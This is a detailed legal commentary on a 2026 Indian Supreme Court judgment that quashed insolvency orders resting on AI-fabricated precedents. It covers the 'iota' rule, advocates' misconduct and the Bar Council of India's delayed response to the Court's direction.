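The NCLAT copied all six citations into paragraph 12 of its decision, in a summary of what the NCLT had held, and evidently looked up none of them. "What about the Appellate Tribunal?" the Supreme Court judges asked, before saying that courts generally trust lawyers on precedents. That is a weak excuse here because, according to the bank, no lawyer had cited the six cases, so the NCLAT was trusting another tribunal.

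Singh's side seems to have missed them too. The Supreme Court of India summarised her case before the NCLAT as two arguments, one about the demerger and one about the 2017 letter, and neither concerned the authorities. If that summary is complete, the people with the strongest motive to find the false authorities failed to do so for more than a year. In the *Greenopolis* case in Delhi, by contrast, opposing lawyers found the problem quickly. Advocates check what the other side cites, but they may be slower to suspect a tribunal of citing cases that don't exist. The defendants' counsel in the Vijayawada case, however, did look up the trial judge's authorities. In TaxGuru's *SC Sets Aside Orders Based on AI-Generated Fake Citations*, the chartered accountant Kartik Sharma reasonably calls a tribunal's own research the harder route to guard against.

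### Human control and the comparison with Bhopal

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe devoted more than a third of an eleven-page judgment to AI in general. They cited Garfield Law, the AI-driven English firm, which had reportedly won a county court judgment for an unpaid fee, and called such a result "gratifying, even inspiring". They wrote that they were resolved to use AI to assist adjudication, while keeping "total and absolute control" and "a human in the loop at every stage".

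The judges reasoned that courts have absorbed earlier technologies without trouble, but that AI can replace a judge's own thinking as well as aid it. In their view, people like to delegate, and a judge who makes a habit of delegating thought will lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood and right from wrong. They described this ability as the product of long training and practice, a *saadhana* (Sanskrit for disciplined striving). They accepted that court judgments cannot settle how AI should be used, and left that to public policy and to regulations then in preparation.

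Having humans in the loop did not prevent the error in this case. Two tribunal members signed the first order and the appeal tribunal reviewed it, and every one of them had the authority to stop the error. The missing step was looking up the citation and reading the passage before the order went out. The judges' demand for "verification" comes closer to requiring this step than their language about control does, but they did not say what verification consists of or who in a tribunal should do it.

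The most widely quoted passage compares false precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices". Indian readers will know this as the gas that escaped from the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The comparison is out of proportion to a dispute about a guarantee, but it helps explain the rule that follows, because people do not accept even a small amount of poison.

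It is less apt when it comes to invisibility. Noor points out in *The Supreme Court Just Caught AI Faking Precedents* that a fabricated precedent "carries the seeds of its own exposure" because anyone can look it up. She supports the judgment but thinks the danger of biased output is better hidden. She describes a 2023 study in which researchers from two Indian institutes tested a model trained on Hindi bail records from Uttar Pradesh. The model's predictions shifted when the researchers swapped Hindu and Muslim names in otherwise similar cases. An order influenced by such a model could cite only real cases and pass every check that the July judgment calls for.

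### The "iota" rule

The Supreme Court of India held that a decision relying on fabricated precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material had a direct or an indirect bearing on the result. A higher court must set a decision aside if even "an iota" of such material entered the decision-making process. The Supreme Court therefore quashed both orders, said that it had formed no opinion on the merits, and sent the bank's application back to the NCLT. It asked the tribunal to decide preferably within two weeks and told the parties to leave matters as they stood until then.

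The judges justified the rule by the integrity of adjudication, and a practical argument supports them. A written order is usually the only evidence of why a court decided as it did. If some of the reasons cite law that does not exist, an appeal court has to guess whether the judge would have reached the same result without them, and the judge's later assurance is weak evidence. The rule removes the need to guess, and it also answers the objection to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's test, because the losing party gets a fresh decision from someone who has considered the actual law.

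Deterrence is a weaker justification for the rule than it looks. A tribunal member whose order is set aside under it suffers embarrassment and perhaps extra work, while the parties pay for another hearing. The judges held that an advocate who cites fabricated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct. They called a judge's reliance on such precedents a "serious lapse" but prescribed no consequence for it.

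Despite the words "no decision", the Court set the orders aside as though they had existed until then, and froze the position in the meantime. The insolvency professional appointed by the 2024 order still had a lawyer at the rehearing in August. Read literally, "no decision" would mean that the 2024 order never legally existed, so the insolvency professional had no authority from the start and other people's dealings with that person might be invalid. In practice, the rule seems to be that a tainted order stands until a higher court removes it, and that the higher court must do so without asking whether the taint mattered.

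"Iota" also raises a question of scope. If an advocate cites one invented case and the judge reads it, rejects the argument and decides for the other side, the material has arguably still entered the decision-making process. If that is enough, the party whose own lawyer cited the false case can have the defeat set aside, and a litigant who expects to lose has a reason to slip one into the written submissions. The judges can't have wanted this. Elsewhere they refer to a judge *relying* on the material, which is the sensible limit, but the widely quoted sentence omits it.

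A similar difficulty arises when a judge cites five genuine authorities and a sixth, on a point the parties never contested, that turns out to be false. The rule appears to require a new hearing even then. The court did not need so wide a rule to decide Singh's appeal, in which all six authorities were defective and concerned the central issue. A later bench could narrow the rule by holding that the *ratio* covers only decisions that rest substantially on fabricated precedents. Until one does, lower courts will probably follow the wider wording, since the judges expressly said they were "declaring" the law.

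### Who pays for a second hearing

The bank had lent money, the borrower had admitted the default, and two tribunals had upheld the bank's claim on the guarantee. The bank then lost both decisions because of research it says it had no part in. Creditors in an insolvency are especially exposed to such reversals, because the assets can lose value during further litigation. The rule can hurt the other side just as easily. If the tribunal had used invented cases to reject the bank's application, the company would have had to defend itself twice.

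Courts can spare the parties this by deciding the merits themselves. According to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*, the Andhra Pradesh High Court recorded a word of caution and then decided the case. The Supreme Court could have done the same in July and ended the dispute. The facts about the guarantee were largely agreed, the question was how to read a deed and two court-approved schemes, and counsel on both sides had addressed the merits.

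The Supreme Court had a respectable reason not to rule on the guarantee itself. If it had, the losing side's only hearing free of false authorities would have been in a court from which there is no appeal. Sending the case back restored a first decision and the right to challenge it. Whether that is worth the delay depends on the case, but the "iota" rule treats the Vijayawada commissioner's report and an insolvency order alike. A fresh hearing on the report would have achieved almost nothing. A proper first decision matters much more for an order that puts a company into insolvency, because the order removes the company's directors at once.

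The body that issued an order can also withdraw it, which is a middle course between an automatic rehearing and a decision on the merits. Noor mentions a tax tribunal in Bengaluru that recalled an order involving about Rs 669 crore after four non-existent citations came to light. Withdrawal is quicker than two appeals if somebody notices the mistake early and the tribunal is willing to admit it.

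### The rehearing

The NCLT delivered its new decision on 24 August 2026, 53 days after the judgment and more than five weeks past the two-week target. The word "preferably" made that target a request, so the tribunal did not breach the order by missing it. Two weeks was never realistic for a contested hearing with written submissions from both sides. The case returned to the same courtroom in Mumbai, but two different members heard it: Vinay Goel and Charanjeet Singh Gulati.

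In *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), the National Company Law Tribunal reduced the case to whether Essel Infraprojects was still liable under the guarantee it had signed in December 2013. It set out the relevant clauses of the deed at length before turning to that question. The bank's case was much as before, except that it could now rely on a ruling from January 2026, when the Supreme Court appeal was pending. The tribunal had held in a related matter that the 2014 scheme did not transfer the guarantee to Pan India Infraprojects.

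Essel Infraprojects replied that the bank was contradicting its own earlier position. When Pan India Infraprojects went into liquidation, the bank had claimed to be one of its secured creditors, arguing that Pan India had taken Essel Infraprojects' place under both the mortgage and the guarantee. Essel Infraprojects also said that the 2017 letter had replaced the original bargain with a new one, and that a change in terms without a guarantor's consent releases the guarantor under Section 133 of the Indian Contract Act. One of the three authorities it cited for this part of its case dated from 2026, so the first tribunal could not have considered it.

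Essel Infraprojects lost again and went back into insolvency four days short of two years after the first order. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* reports that the tribunal found a debt and a default, held that the bank had applied in time, and rejected the argument that the transfer of the land had discharged the guarantee.

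The result is only weak evidence that the six false authorities made no difference, because different members heard fuller arguments and had the January ruling in front of them. The rule also did not cause most of the two years' delay, because Singh had already appealed on the guarantee itself before anyone is known to have raised the false authorities, and those appeals would have taken time anyway. The rule clearly added 53 days, another set of legal fees, and the risk of a second round of appeals on a question that the Supreme Court had before it and did not answer.

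In their history of the case, Goel and Gulati wrote that the Supreme Court had set aside the earlier orders and sent the matter back for fresh consideration, but they did not give the reason. Their order also cites one of the bank's authorities as "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7", with a slash where a digit should be. This is almost certainly a typing error rather than a fabrication. But a reader who looks up that citation will not find the case, and the July judgment gives lower courts no test for telling such an error from an iota of fake material.

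## What the Court held about advocates and told the Bar Council to do

Only two short passages of the July judgment are about advocates. In paragraph 7, the Court held that an advocate who cites unverified AI precedents commits misconduct, and in paragraph 9 it gave its order to the BCI. The Court did not mention the Advocates Act or any earlier ruling on what misconduct means in either passage.

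### The misconduct holding

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India called for zero tolerance of "producing, citing or using" unverified AI-generated precedents. They then called it "a misconduct on the part of an advocate to cite such judgments without verification".

"Such judgments" refers to the AI-generated precedents in the previous sentence. The misconduct therefore requires both that an AI system made up the authority and that the advocate did not check it. An advocate who copies a genuine case from a chatbot without looking it up has been careless, but falls outside the holding because no AI system generated that precedent. On a strict reading, an advocate who copies a non-existent case from an old brief also falls outside it. This gives advocates a reason to deny using AI, and a disciplinary committee would then have to work out where the citation came from.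 It would be simpler to charge the advocate with citing a non-existent case without looking it up, which is careless whatever the source.

The judges wrote "misconduct" rather than "professional misconduct", but this makes little difference because Section 35 of the Act covers "professional or other misconduct". The holding is difficult to apply mainly because the judges did not say what counts as verification, or whether an advocate who honestly believed a cited case was real is guilty of misconduct.

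At the end of the paragraph the judges declared zero tolerance for anyone who would "cite, refer to, or rely on such material", this time without the words about verification. Their next sentence limits the judgment to people who present or rely on fake material "as if it were a court precedent". Without that limit, the declaration, read literally, would cover Madhavi Divan, who referred to all six false authorities to expose them.

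### The order to the BCI

Prohibition alone was "not sufficient", the judges wrote, and "consequential action" had to follow. They directed the BCI:

- "to constitute a committee and deliberate on this issue" of advocates submitting fake material as precedent;
- to "prescribe a guiding principle to prevent such occurrences";
- to prescribe "the disciplinary action that will follow a violation of the norms".

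The BCI "must take up this issue with utmost seriousness", they added, and "deliberate earnestly".

The task is small. The judges asked for "a guiding principle", in the singular, so one sentence telling advocates to open and read every authority before citing it would arguably be enough. The BCI does not have to write a general policy on AI. The judges did not say who should sit on the committee, and their July order leaves out the outside experts and the report to the Court that they had informally requested in May.

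The part about disciplinary action is the hardest to carry out. "Will follow" suggests an automatic penalty, but the BCI cannot create one because Section 35 leaves the choice of penalty to a disciplinary committee that has heard the advocate. The BCI can instead publish guidance on which penalty suits which conduct, as sentencing guidelines do for criminal courts.

### What the reports added

The news agency report in Telangana Today reproduced both passages almost word for word. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* differed from them only in making "guiding principle" plural.

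Summaries for lawyers went further. RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLT and NCLAT Orders* says the Court told the BCI to prescribe verification requirements and draw up principles for the responsible use of AI. The judges did not lay down a duty to check every AI-generated proposition, citation or excerpt against an authoritative source, though RawLaw lists one as part of the ruling. Such a rule would be sensible, and the BCI had told Parliament much the same in June.

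*Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Integrity, and The Rule Of Law*, an analysis by the law firm IndiaLaw, says the Court held that lawyers cannot escape responsibility by blaming the AI. That is a fair inference from what the Court said about misconduct, but it is not a holding, since no lawyer in the case had tried that excuse. IndiaLaw also describes the committee's task as recommending disciplinary measures, whereas the judges told the BCI to prescribe them. A committee's recommendation binds nobody until the BCI adopts it, so if the BCI shelved the committee's report, it would have done what IndiaLaw describes without complying with the order.

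### No deadline and no next hearing

The judges gave the BCI no deadline. The two weeks in paragraph 20 applied only to the NCLT's rehearing. The judges set no date to review the BCI's progress and did not ask it to report back. They also did not tell the Court's registry to send it a copy of the judgment. The BCI was not a named party to the appeal, and the judgment records no argument on its behalf.

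In the last paragraph the judges disposed of the appeal, which ended the case. Had they kept it pending, it would have come back before them on a fixed date, and they could have asked what the BCI had done. Now somebody would have to complain to the Court, and it is not obvious who would, since neither the bank nor Singh gains anything from a rule for advocates. A contempt petition against the BCI would have to show wilful disobedience, which is difficult when the order sets no deadline and the BCI can answer that it is still deliberating earnestly.

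Five days later, in *Ajay Vijh versus Indian Banks Association & Ors* (2026), the same two judges ordered an audit of the disciplinary system. They again told the BCI to form a committee, but this time they listed ten matters for it to examine, including the number of complaints each State Bar Council receives and how long it takes to decide them. They wanted litigants' representatives and data analysts to take part, and required an affidavit on the action taken. Although they allowed the appeal, they kept this case open, scheduling another hearing for 31 August 2026, mainly to discuss continuing education for lawyers, and inviting the BCI to file an affidavit a week earlier.

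The BCI had taken part in *Ajay Vijh*, which may explain some of the difference. The judges may also have expected to follow up the July direction in *Gummadi*, the Vijayawada case, where the BCI had been on notice since February. They did not say so in the July judgment, though, and an order that depends on a different case for enforcement is weak.

### "Misconduct" for advocates and a "serious lapse" for judges

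Immediately after the sentence on advocates, the judges wrote that it is "equally" a "serious lapse" for a judge to rely on fake AI-generated material. The consequences are not equal, because misconduct can lead to proceedings under Section 35 and the loss of an advocate's licence. "Serious lapse" is not a term from any disciplinary statute, and its only consequence is that a higher court sets the decision aside.

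SCC Times missed this distinction when it reported that the Court had found a serious lapse "both on the part of the Bar and the Bench".

Abraham's *AI in the dock* and Verdictum reported that in *Gummadi*, in February, the same two judges had also used "misconduct" for decisions based on fake rulings. In July they used the word only for advocates. Their direction starts with "So far as the responsibility of the bar is concerned", but there is no matching paragraph on the responsibility of the bench.

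Some difference in how judges and advocates are treated is defensible. Judges who can lose their posts over a mistake in a judgment are easier to intimidate, so legal systems generally correct judicial error by appeal and reserve discipline for worse conduct. The BCI also has no power over judges. But the outcome is strange on these facts. According to the bank's affidavit, the tribunal had found the six authorities itself. Yet the Court exposed only advocates to discipline, and it had not found that any of them had done anything wrong.

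Judges have more guidance on checking precedents than advocates, who face a penalty but have no standard that tells them when they have checked enough. The Supreme Court's November 2025 white paper on AI in the judiciary calls on judges and their staff to independently verify any list of precedents that an AI tool produces. As Law and Other Things points out, the white paper does not cover lawyers' use of AI and has no means of enforcement.

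### Is the misconduct holding binding?

The BCI must obey the order because the Supreme Court made it, but the holding on misconduct may not bind disciplinary committees. A committee in Kerala, for example, must treat an unverified citation as misconduct if paragraph 7 is law "declared" under Article 141, but not if it is *obiter*, a remark beyond what the case required.

There is a good argument that it is *obiter*. The Court had to decide whether two tribunal orders could stand, and it could have set both aside without mentioning advocates. It made no finding that any advocate had cited the material. After the passages on AI and the direction to the BCI, paragraph 10 opens "Returning to the facts of the case", which suggests the judges saw those passages as a departure from the facts. They also conceded that court rulings could not settle the use of AI. As far as the judgment shows, nobody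 argued what misconduct means. In *Municipal Corporation of Delhi v. Gurnam Kaur* (1989), the Supreme Court said that a ruling on a point that was not argued does not bind later courts.

The judges, however, wrote that it was "necessary to clarify the position of law" on hallucinated material, and they did so in paragraph 7. They plainly meant that paragraph to be followed, because their direction to the BCI makes little sense unless citing such material is already wrong. Indian courts also give great weight to the Supreme Court's considered statements, even when they are *obiter*, and a State Bar Council has good reason to do the same because its decisions can reach that Court on appeal.

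The wording slightly supports the first argument. The judges used "declare" when they said that a tainted decision is no decision, and again for zero tolerance, but not in the sentence about misconduct. That sentence is probably *obiter*, though highly persuasive, and disciplinary committees will ordinarily follow it. An advocate with an unusual case could still ask the Supreme Court to reconsider it, starting with the older rulings that the July bench did not discuss.

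### Negligence and misconduct

The leading ruling arose from a feud among lawyers in Poona. Twelve advocates complained about two colleagues, P.D. Khandekar and A.N. Agavane. The BCI's disciplinary committee found that the two had drawn up an affidavit in which a couple stated that they had married that day by Hindu rites, when no wedding had taken place. It also found that the two lawyers had charged a woman Rs 45 for an affidavit that was supposed to give land to her granddaughter without stamp duty. The committee suspended Khandekar for four months and Agavane for two.

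The Supreme Court dropped the proceedings in *Pandurang Dattatreya Khandekar vs The Bar Council Of Maharashtra* in October 1983. Writing for three judges, Justice Sen (1983) found "abundant evidence" of wrong legal advice but "considerable doubt" about misconduct. Negligence "unaccompanied by any moral delinquency" was not misconduct. The test was whether respectable colleagues would reasonably regard the conduct as "disgraceful or dishonourable", so that the advocate was unworthy to remain in the profession.

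An honest advocate who trusted a chatbot is not guilty under that test. The July bench had two judges and could not overrule a bench of three, so *Khandekar* prevails if the two rulings conflict.

They may not conflict, because the Court has long treated gross negligence separately. Twenty years before *Khandekar*, the Supreme Court of India (1963) ordered the removal of an advocate, P, from the rolls for five years because he had grossly delayed filing a bill of costs without an acceptable explanation. The Court accepted that mere negligence or an error of judgment was not misconduct, but said that "different considerations arose" when the negligence was gross. It also warned against too narrow a view of moral turpitude, which it took to cover unethical conduct as well as dishonesty. Justice Sen cited this ruling with approval, so *Khandekar* is hard to read as abolishing the exception.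 In *V.P. Kumaravelu v. Bar Council of India* (1997), which concerned a government pleader accused of neglecting his cases, the Court again said that negligence without moral turpitude or delinquency may not be misconduct but that gross negligence is.

Justice Thakkar (1988), in *An Advocate v. Bar Council Of India And Anr*, distinguished "tolerable" from "culpable" negligence by advocates. The BCI had suspended an advocate for three years for withdrawing a client's suit as settled when, according to the client, it was not. The advocate said he had been told of the settlement by an old client who had brought the new one to him. Justice Thakkar suggested measuring an advocate against a reasonably equipped, prudent practitioner with a reasonable workload. He left it to disciplinary committees to draw the line, with the BCI's conduct rules as a guide.

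The case for treating a failure to verify citations as culpable is fairly strong. Looking up a citation takes a minute, which a prudent practitioner with a normal workload can spare. The risk is also well known by now, particularly because of the Supreme Court's oral warning of 13 February, which Shrivastava reported. With each further warning, it becomes harder to call a failure to check an oversight rather than indifference to whether the court is misled. The harm also falls on different people than in *Khandekar* and *An Advocate*, where the advocates were accused of failing clients who had chosen them and could sue them. A false citation misleads the judge and costs the other side money, and neither of them chose the advocate.

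The opposing argument rests on fairness to the accused. An advocate who believed a citation was genuine has made the kind of mistake that *Khandekar* protects. Lawyers' mistakes about the law can do just as much damage without a computer, yet nobody proposes to suspend advocates who misread a real judgment. The Court has continued to protect honest mistakes this year. SCC Times' *From Misuse of Court Live-Streams to the Release of Elderly* (2026) reports a July ruling that stopped the prosecution of a litigant and his counsel over their pleadings, because a "wrong" statement is not the same as a "false" one. That ruling concerned crime rather than discipline, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

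*Ajay Vijh* can be used both for and against an advocate accused over a hallucinated case. The advocate in *Ajay Vijh* had told a bank that a company owned all the land it was offering as security, although part of it had been sold three years earlier. The bank had his name put on an industry list of people involved in fraud. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe ordered its removal because fraud requires deliberate intent, not just negligence. Advocates accused over hallucinated cases will quote that reasoning. But the judges also told the bank to take its evidence to the State Bar Council if it thought him guilty of negligence or misconduct, which would be pointless if negligence could never lead to discipline.

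Citing an invented case without any check now looks like gross negligence, and a disciplinary committee could reach that result under the older rulings alone. The July sentence goes further because it does not distinguish between degrees of fault. If later courts keep it consistent with *Khandekar*, they will probably read "without verification" as meaning without any serious attempt at verification.

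### Can a State Bar Council act before there is a new rule?

An advocate can be disciplined for citing unverified precedents even before the BCI prescribes the norms the Court ordered. Section 35 does not require a rule that names the particular form of misconduct, and the BCI took the same view in its June answer to Parliament. The judges also used the present tense when they said that unverified citation is misconduct, and they told the BCI to prevent it and specify the penalty.

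A council can't treat the July judgment as a substitute for a case against the individual advocate. In *Ajay Vijh*, the Supreme Court of India repeated its 1998 statement that the penal provisions of the Act "have to be strictly construed" and that the council must establish the charge before punishing anyone. It also quoted its 1975 ruling in *Bar Council of Maharashtra v. M.V. Dabholkar*, which requires a State Bar Council to decide for itself whether there is reason to believe the advocate is guilty. A council must therefore assess a judge's referral as it would any other complaint, though the referral will no doubt be persuasive.

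The charge also has to be specific. Justice Thakkar criticised a State Bar Council that had taken evidence without first telling the advocate exactly what he was accused of. "Misuse of AI" would be too vague, whereas an adequate charge would say that the advocate cited three nonexistent cases on a stated date without looking for them in any law report.

The standard of proof is unsettled. *Khandekar* requires a "convincing preponderance of evidence", which is more than in a civil suit but less than in a criminal trial. Justice Thakkar called disciplinary cases quasi-criminal and insisted on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The difference matters mainly for proving what the advocate did beforehand, since the main witness to that is usually the advocate. Anyone with a database can establish whether a cited case exists. The Court does overturn weak findings. LatestLaws describes a case in which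 the BCI found an advocate guilty of negligence over a petition, even though his client had said on oath that he was satisfied, and the Court cleared him.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an advocate asks a chatbot for authorities on bank guarantees and files written submissions citing three of them without looking any up. None of the three exists. The judges had this conduct in mind in July, and the charge is easy to prove from the filing. She will rely on *Khandekar* and say she honestly believed the cases were real. But she did nothing to check, and every Indian lawyer has had reason to know of the danger since at least July, so a committee would probably find gross negligence. If she admits the mistake as soon as the other side raises it, a reprimand seems about right. If she insists that the cases are real, or produces a made-up copy of one, she is being dishonest, not just careless,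 and the debate about negligence no longer helps her.

The second advocate is more careful. He confirms the case's name and citation in a database, but then copies into his submissions a paragraph that the chatbot attributed to the case and that isn't in the judgment. He can say that he verified the judgment, which is literally what paragraph 7 requires. That defence would probably fail, because two of the six authorities the Supreme Court counted had correct citations but non-existent paragraphs, and the judges targeted fake "material" as well as fake cases. A prudent practitioner would also read a paragraph in the original before quoting it, which he could easily have done with the judgment already open.

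Even so, his fault is much closer to the tolerable kind, because he tried to check and stopped too early. In the similar Pinsent Masons error, which the July judges described in their footnote, a junior lawyer accepted the invented quotation and the supervising partners missed it. The firm then made things worse by sending the court a misleading explanation that the software had also helped to write, and it eventually reported itself to its regulator. For the Indian advocate, a committee that applied *Khandekar* could reasonably dismiss the charge, while one that applied the July sentence strictly would reprimand him. A clear guiding principle from the BCI would make the most difference in this case.

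In the third case, an advocate in Lucknow uses AI to help prepare a compilation of authorities and sends it to an advocate-on-record in Delhi, who files it in the Supreme Court under her own name. Two of the authorities are false. The advocate-on-record answers to the Court for the filing, but that does not by itself make her guilty of misconduct. It is arguable whether she "cited" the cases, but the judges also spoke of "producing" such material, and that word fits filing a compilation well.

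Her position depends on what she did before she signed. Justice Thakkar's questions in 1988 are the closest guide, because he too was considering an advocate who said he had relied in good faith on what someone else told him. If she asked her colleague whether he had checked the authorities, he said yes, and nothing looked wrong, her reliance was perhaps imprudent but hardly disgraceful. If she signs whatever arrives without opening it, she has not tried to verify anything and is in much the same position as the advocate who checked nothing. The Lucknow advocate's own State Bar Council could charge him with supplying the false cases, even though someone else's name is on the filing. The case against him is the stronger of the two, since he used the AI tool and knew that the compilation was going to the Supreme Court.

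## What the Bar Council of India has done since July 2026

Searches of the web and the legal press on 6 December 2026 found no sign that the BCI had done anything the July judgment told it to do. They found no committee on fabricated precedents, no guiding principle and no penalties. The BCI may still have acted, because the searches did not cover its website and it could have formed a committee without announcing it. The legal press would probably have reported a new rule for every advocate in India, so an unannounced committee is more likely than an unreported rule.

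Two later events are weak evidence that no rule exists, since either would have been a natural occasion to mention BCI guidance. On 15 October, Supreme Court judges criticised an advocate-on-record over a compilation of allegedly invented cases. *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* (Thyagarajan) mentions no BCI norm. On 21 November, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked CLEA, a legal education body, for model rules on disclosing the use of AI in legal work, according to The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules, mandatory legal aid* (2026).

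### A faster response to *Ajay Vijh*

The BCI reacted much faster to *Ajay Vijh*, the 7 July ruling in which the same two judges ordered an audit of the disciplinary system. One day later it announced measures to carry out that judgment (SCC Online's *BCI to Constitute Committees, Establish National Legal Academy Following SC Directions* (2026)). According to webindia123's *BCI to set up committees next week* (2026), the BCI planned to meet the following week to set up committees and expert groups, and called the ruling a "historic affirmation" of the profession's independence and self-regulation.

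The BCI had reasons to prefer the *Ajay Vijh* judgment, which praised the profession's independence, while the July judgment demanded penalties for advocates without accusing them of anything in particular. *Ajay Vijh* also came with a follow-up hearing, so the BCI knew that the judges would ask what it had done. There is no sign that the BCI gave fabricated precedents to one of the same committees, though this would have been sensible, since an audit of complaints ought to count such cases anyway.

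### No reported hearing in *Gummadi*

The judges' best opportunity to question the BCI was *Gummadi*, the Vijayawada property case. The BCI had been on notice there since February, and in May the bench had asked it for an expert committee and a report. The searches found no account of a hearing after 2 July, but they did not include the Court's own case records. The legal press seldom reports short adjournments, so the case may have come up again unreported.

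If the petition is still pending, the February order still bars the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report. The parties to the suit, which was filed in 2019, would then be waiting on a case that the Supreme Court has kept open largely because of AI.

The July judgment has also made *Gummadi* easy to decide, because the "iota" rule requires the bench to set aside the trial judge's order. The bench could do that in a few lines, but this would close the only known case in which it had asked the BCI for a report on this subject, unless it kept that part open.

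### Thirty-nine days for a circular on social media

The BCI can write national guidance quickly when it wants to. On 8 June, about five weeks after the Supreme Court had asked for an expert committee on AI, it formed a sub-committee on the use of social media by advocates, law students and interns. Its General Council approved the resulting guidance on 11 July, and the BCI issued a circular on 17 July, 39 days after forming the sub-committee. By 6 December, 157 days had passed since the AI direction.

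The dates come from SCC Online's *Promotional Reels, Client Testimonials, Legal Influencers* (2026), which summarises the circular in 32 points. The BCI changed the text after the council had approved it, since the circular refers to a notice that the Supreme Court issued on 14 July in *Anil Pandey v. Bar Council of India*, a petition about promotional reels and influencer deals. The BCI therefore had time to add a paragraph about the judgment of 2 July, but SCC Online doesn't mention one.

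The comparison is a little unfair to the BCI, because the circular mostly applies existing duties to social media, including Rule 36's ban on advertising and soliciting clients. The BCI said it was not creating a new ethical code. A norm on false citations might need more thought, particularly about penalties. But the BCI told Parliament in June that existing duties already cover false citations, so it could have issued a similar circular restating those duties.

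The BCI also put a good deal of effort into distribution. In a letter sent with the circular, the Bar Council of India (2026) told State Bar Councils not to treat it as "a routine communication". They must:

- send it individually to every advocate on their rolls, since posting it on a website does not count as full compliance;
- require every bar association to adopt it;
- appoint a committee or officer to examine complaints, and open an email address or other channel for them;
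- collect reports from bar associations on what they have done.

Law schools must hold orientation sessions and obtain a signed undertaking from each student at admission and again before every internship.

Eleven days later, on 28 July, the Bar Council of India (2026) forwarded a Supreme Court order made on 24 July in *Harshita Grover v. Union of India*. The order temporarily barred people from posting recordings of court hearings without permission. The BCI told State Bar Councils to display the order and the circular on their homepages and to report back with a link within three working days. The Supreme Court had given the BCI no deadline for the AI direction.

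Forwarding an order is much easier than writing a norm, and the BCI also used the letter to point out that its own circular had "already addressed the same institutional concern". Still, it could have sent the July judgment to every advocate in the same way. An advocate personally warned about paragraph 7 could hardly plead ignorance of the risk in a later disciplinary case.

New advocates must sign an undertaking when they enrol, but Bar and Bench's *BCI lays down regulations on social media ethics for lawyers* reports that existing advocates need not sign anything. That exemption is tolerable in a circular aimed partly at students filming themselves in court. It would not suit false citations, because nearly everything that reaches a judge comes from advocates who have already enrolled.

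### What the circular says about AI

The circular prohibits advocates, students and interns from making or sharing AI-generated images, deepfake videos, cloned voices and face-swapped pictures that falsely depict judges, courts, lawyers, clients or proceedings. The Wire's *Digital Space Increasingly Used for Misinformation* reports that the circular also bars AI-generated material that trivialises court proceedings or legal practice.

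The circular also covers "legal misinformation", which includes fake judgments, fabricated citations, doctored court records and false claims to have appeared in a case. It isn't a response to the July judgment, though these terms make it look like one, because it concerns what people publish online. An advocate who posts an invented Supreme Court ruling to attract clients breaches the circular, but it barely addresses the July judges' worry that advocates would use such rulings in written submissions. SCC Online's summary doesn't mention any instruction to check an authority before citing it in court.

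The timing also rules it out as compliance, because the BCI formed the social-media sub-committee 24 days before the direction existed.

The BCI could make a modest argument the other way. In its forwarding letter, it tells State Bar Councils to make advocates aware of the standards on "misuse of artificial intelligence or synthetic content", a phrase that ordinarily covers false citations. But the phrase is too vague to support a disciplinary charge, and it gives advocates no guidance on how to check a case.

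The circular's treatment of penalties is more useful as a model. It proposes classifying breaches as minor, serious or aggravated, with proportionate corrective, regulatory or disciplinary responses. Under the forwarding letter, the local committee or officer should counsel first-time violators and refer serious or repeated violations to the competent authority. The BCI could adapt this to citations by providing counselling for an advocate who immediately admits to a single invented case, and sending one who defends it with a made-up copy to a disciplinary committee.

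Section 35 is an obstacle to the counselling, though, because it requires State Bar Councils to send suspected misconduct to a disciplinary committee. An official could counsel a first offender instead only if some careless AI citations fall short of misconduct, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in its older rulings on negligence. The BCI would have to define which careless citations count as misconduct.

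### Possible reasons for the delay

The BCI may have been waiting for the Supreme Court to finish its regulations on AI in courts. Public comments on the Court's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) closed on 15 July. Waiting would avoid two conflicting sets of duties, but the judges who issued the July direction knew about the regulations and still directed the BCI to act.

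From August, the BCI also had trouble with a case about certain notifications it had issued. The Supreme Court Observer (2026), a website that follows the Court's work, reports that on 14 August the Court gave the BCI two weeks to file an affidavit. By 2 September it had filed none, and the next day a bench led by the Chief Justice ruled that the BCI had issued the notifications without any authority of law. The missed deadline makes it doubtful that a deadline in the July judgment would have been enough to produce a committee, though it would at least have made the BCI's default visible.

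Another petition challenges the long tenure of the BCI's chairman. Among other things, it questions whether the General Council had authorised a 13 August direction not to enrol that year's graduates of NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad. The BCI withdrew the direction the same day, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge against prolonged tenure of BCI Chairperson*.

The BCI's membership was also about to change. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court issues directions for faster election of new Bar Council* reports that the BCI undertook to involve the Attorney General and the Solicitor General before any major policy decision. A national norm on AI and citations would surely count as major policy, so the undertaking adds a step. Involving the Attorney General could also improve the norm, because he told the Court in May that he had suggestions.

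None of this explains July, when the BCI was able to approve and distribute a long circular on another subject.

### How much checking to require

The BCI can draw on existing guidance. The American Bar Association, the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread all of them if she has tested the tool on a smaller sample. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors before submitting it.

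A sliding scale makes much less sense for citations than for contracts, where rereading thousands of documents would defeat the purpose of the software. A brief contains perhaps a few dozen citations, and a tool that gets the first twenty right can still fabricate the next one.

In its answer to Parliament, the BCI told advocates to check everything an AI tool produces against an authoritative source. That is a better rule for this purpose. If the BCI made it the guiding principle, an advocate who looked up a case but copied an invented paragraph from a chatbot would clearly breach it, because the rule covers quotations.

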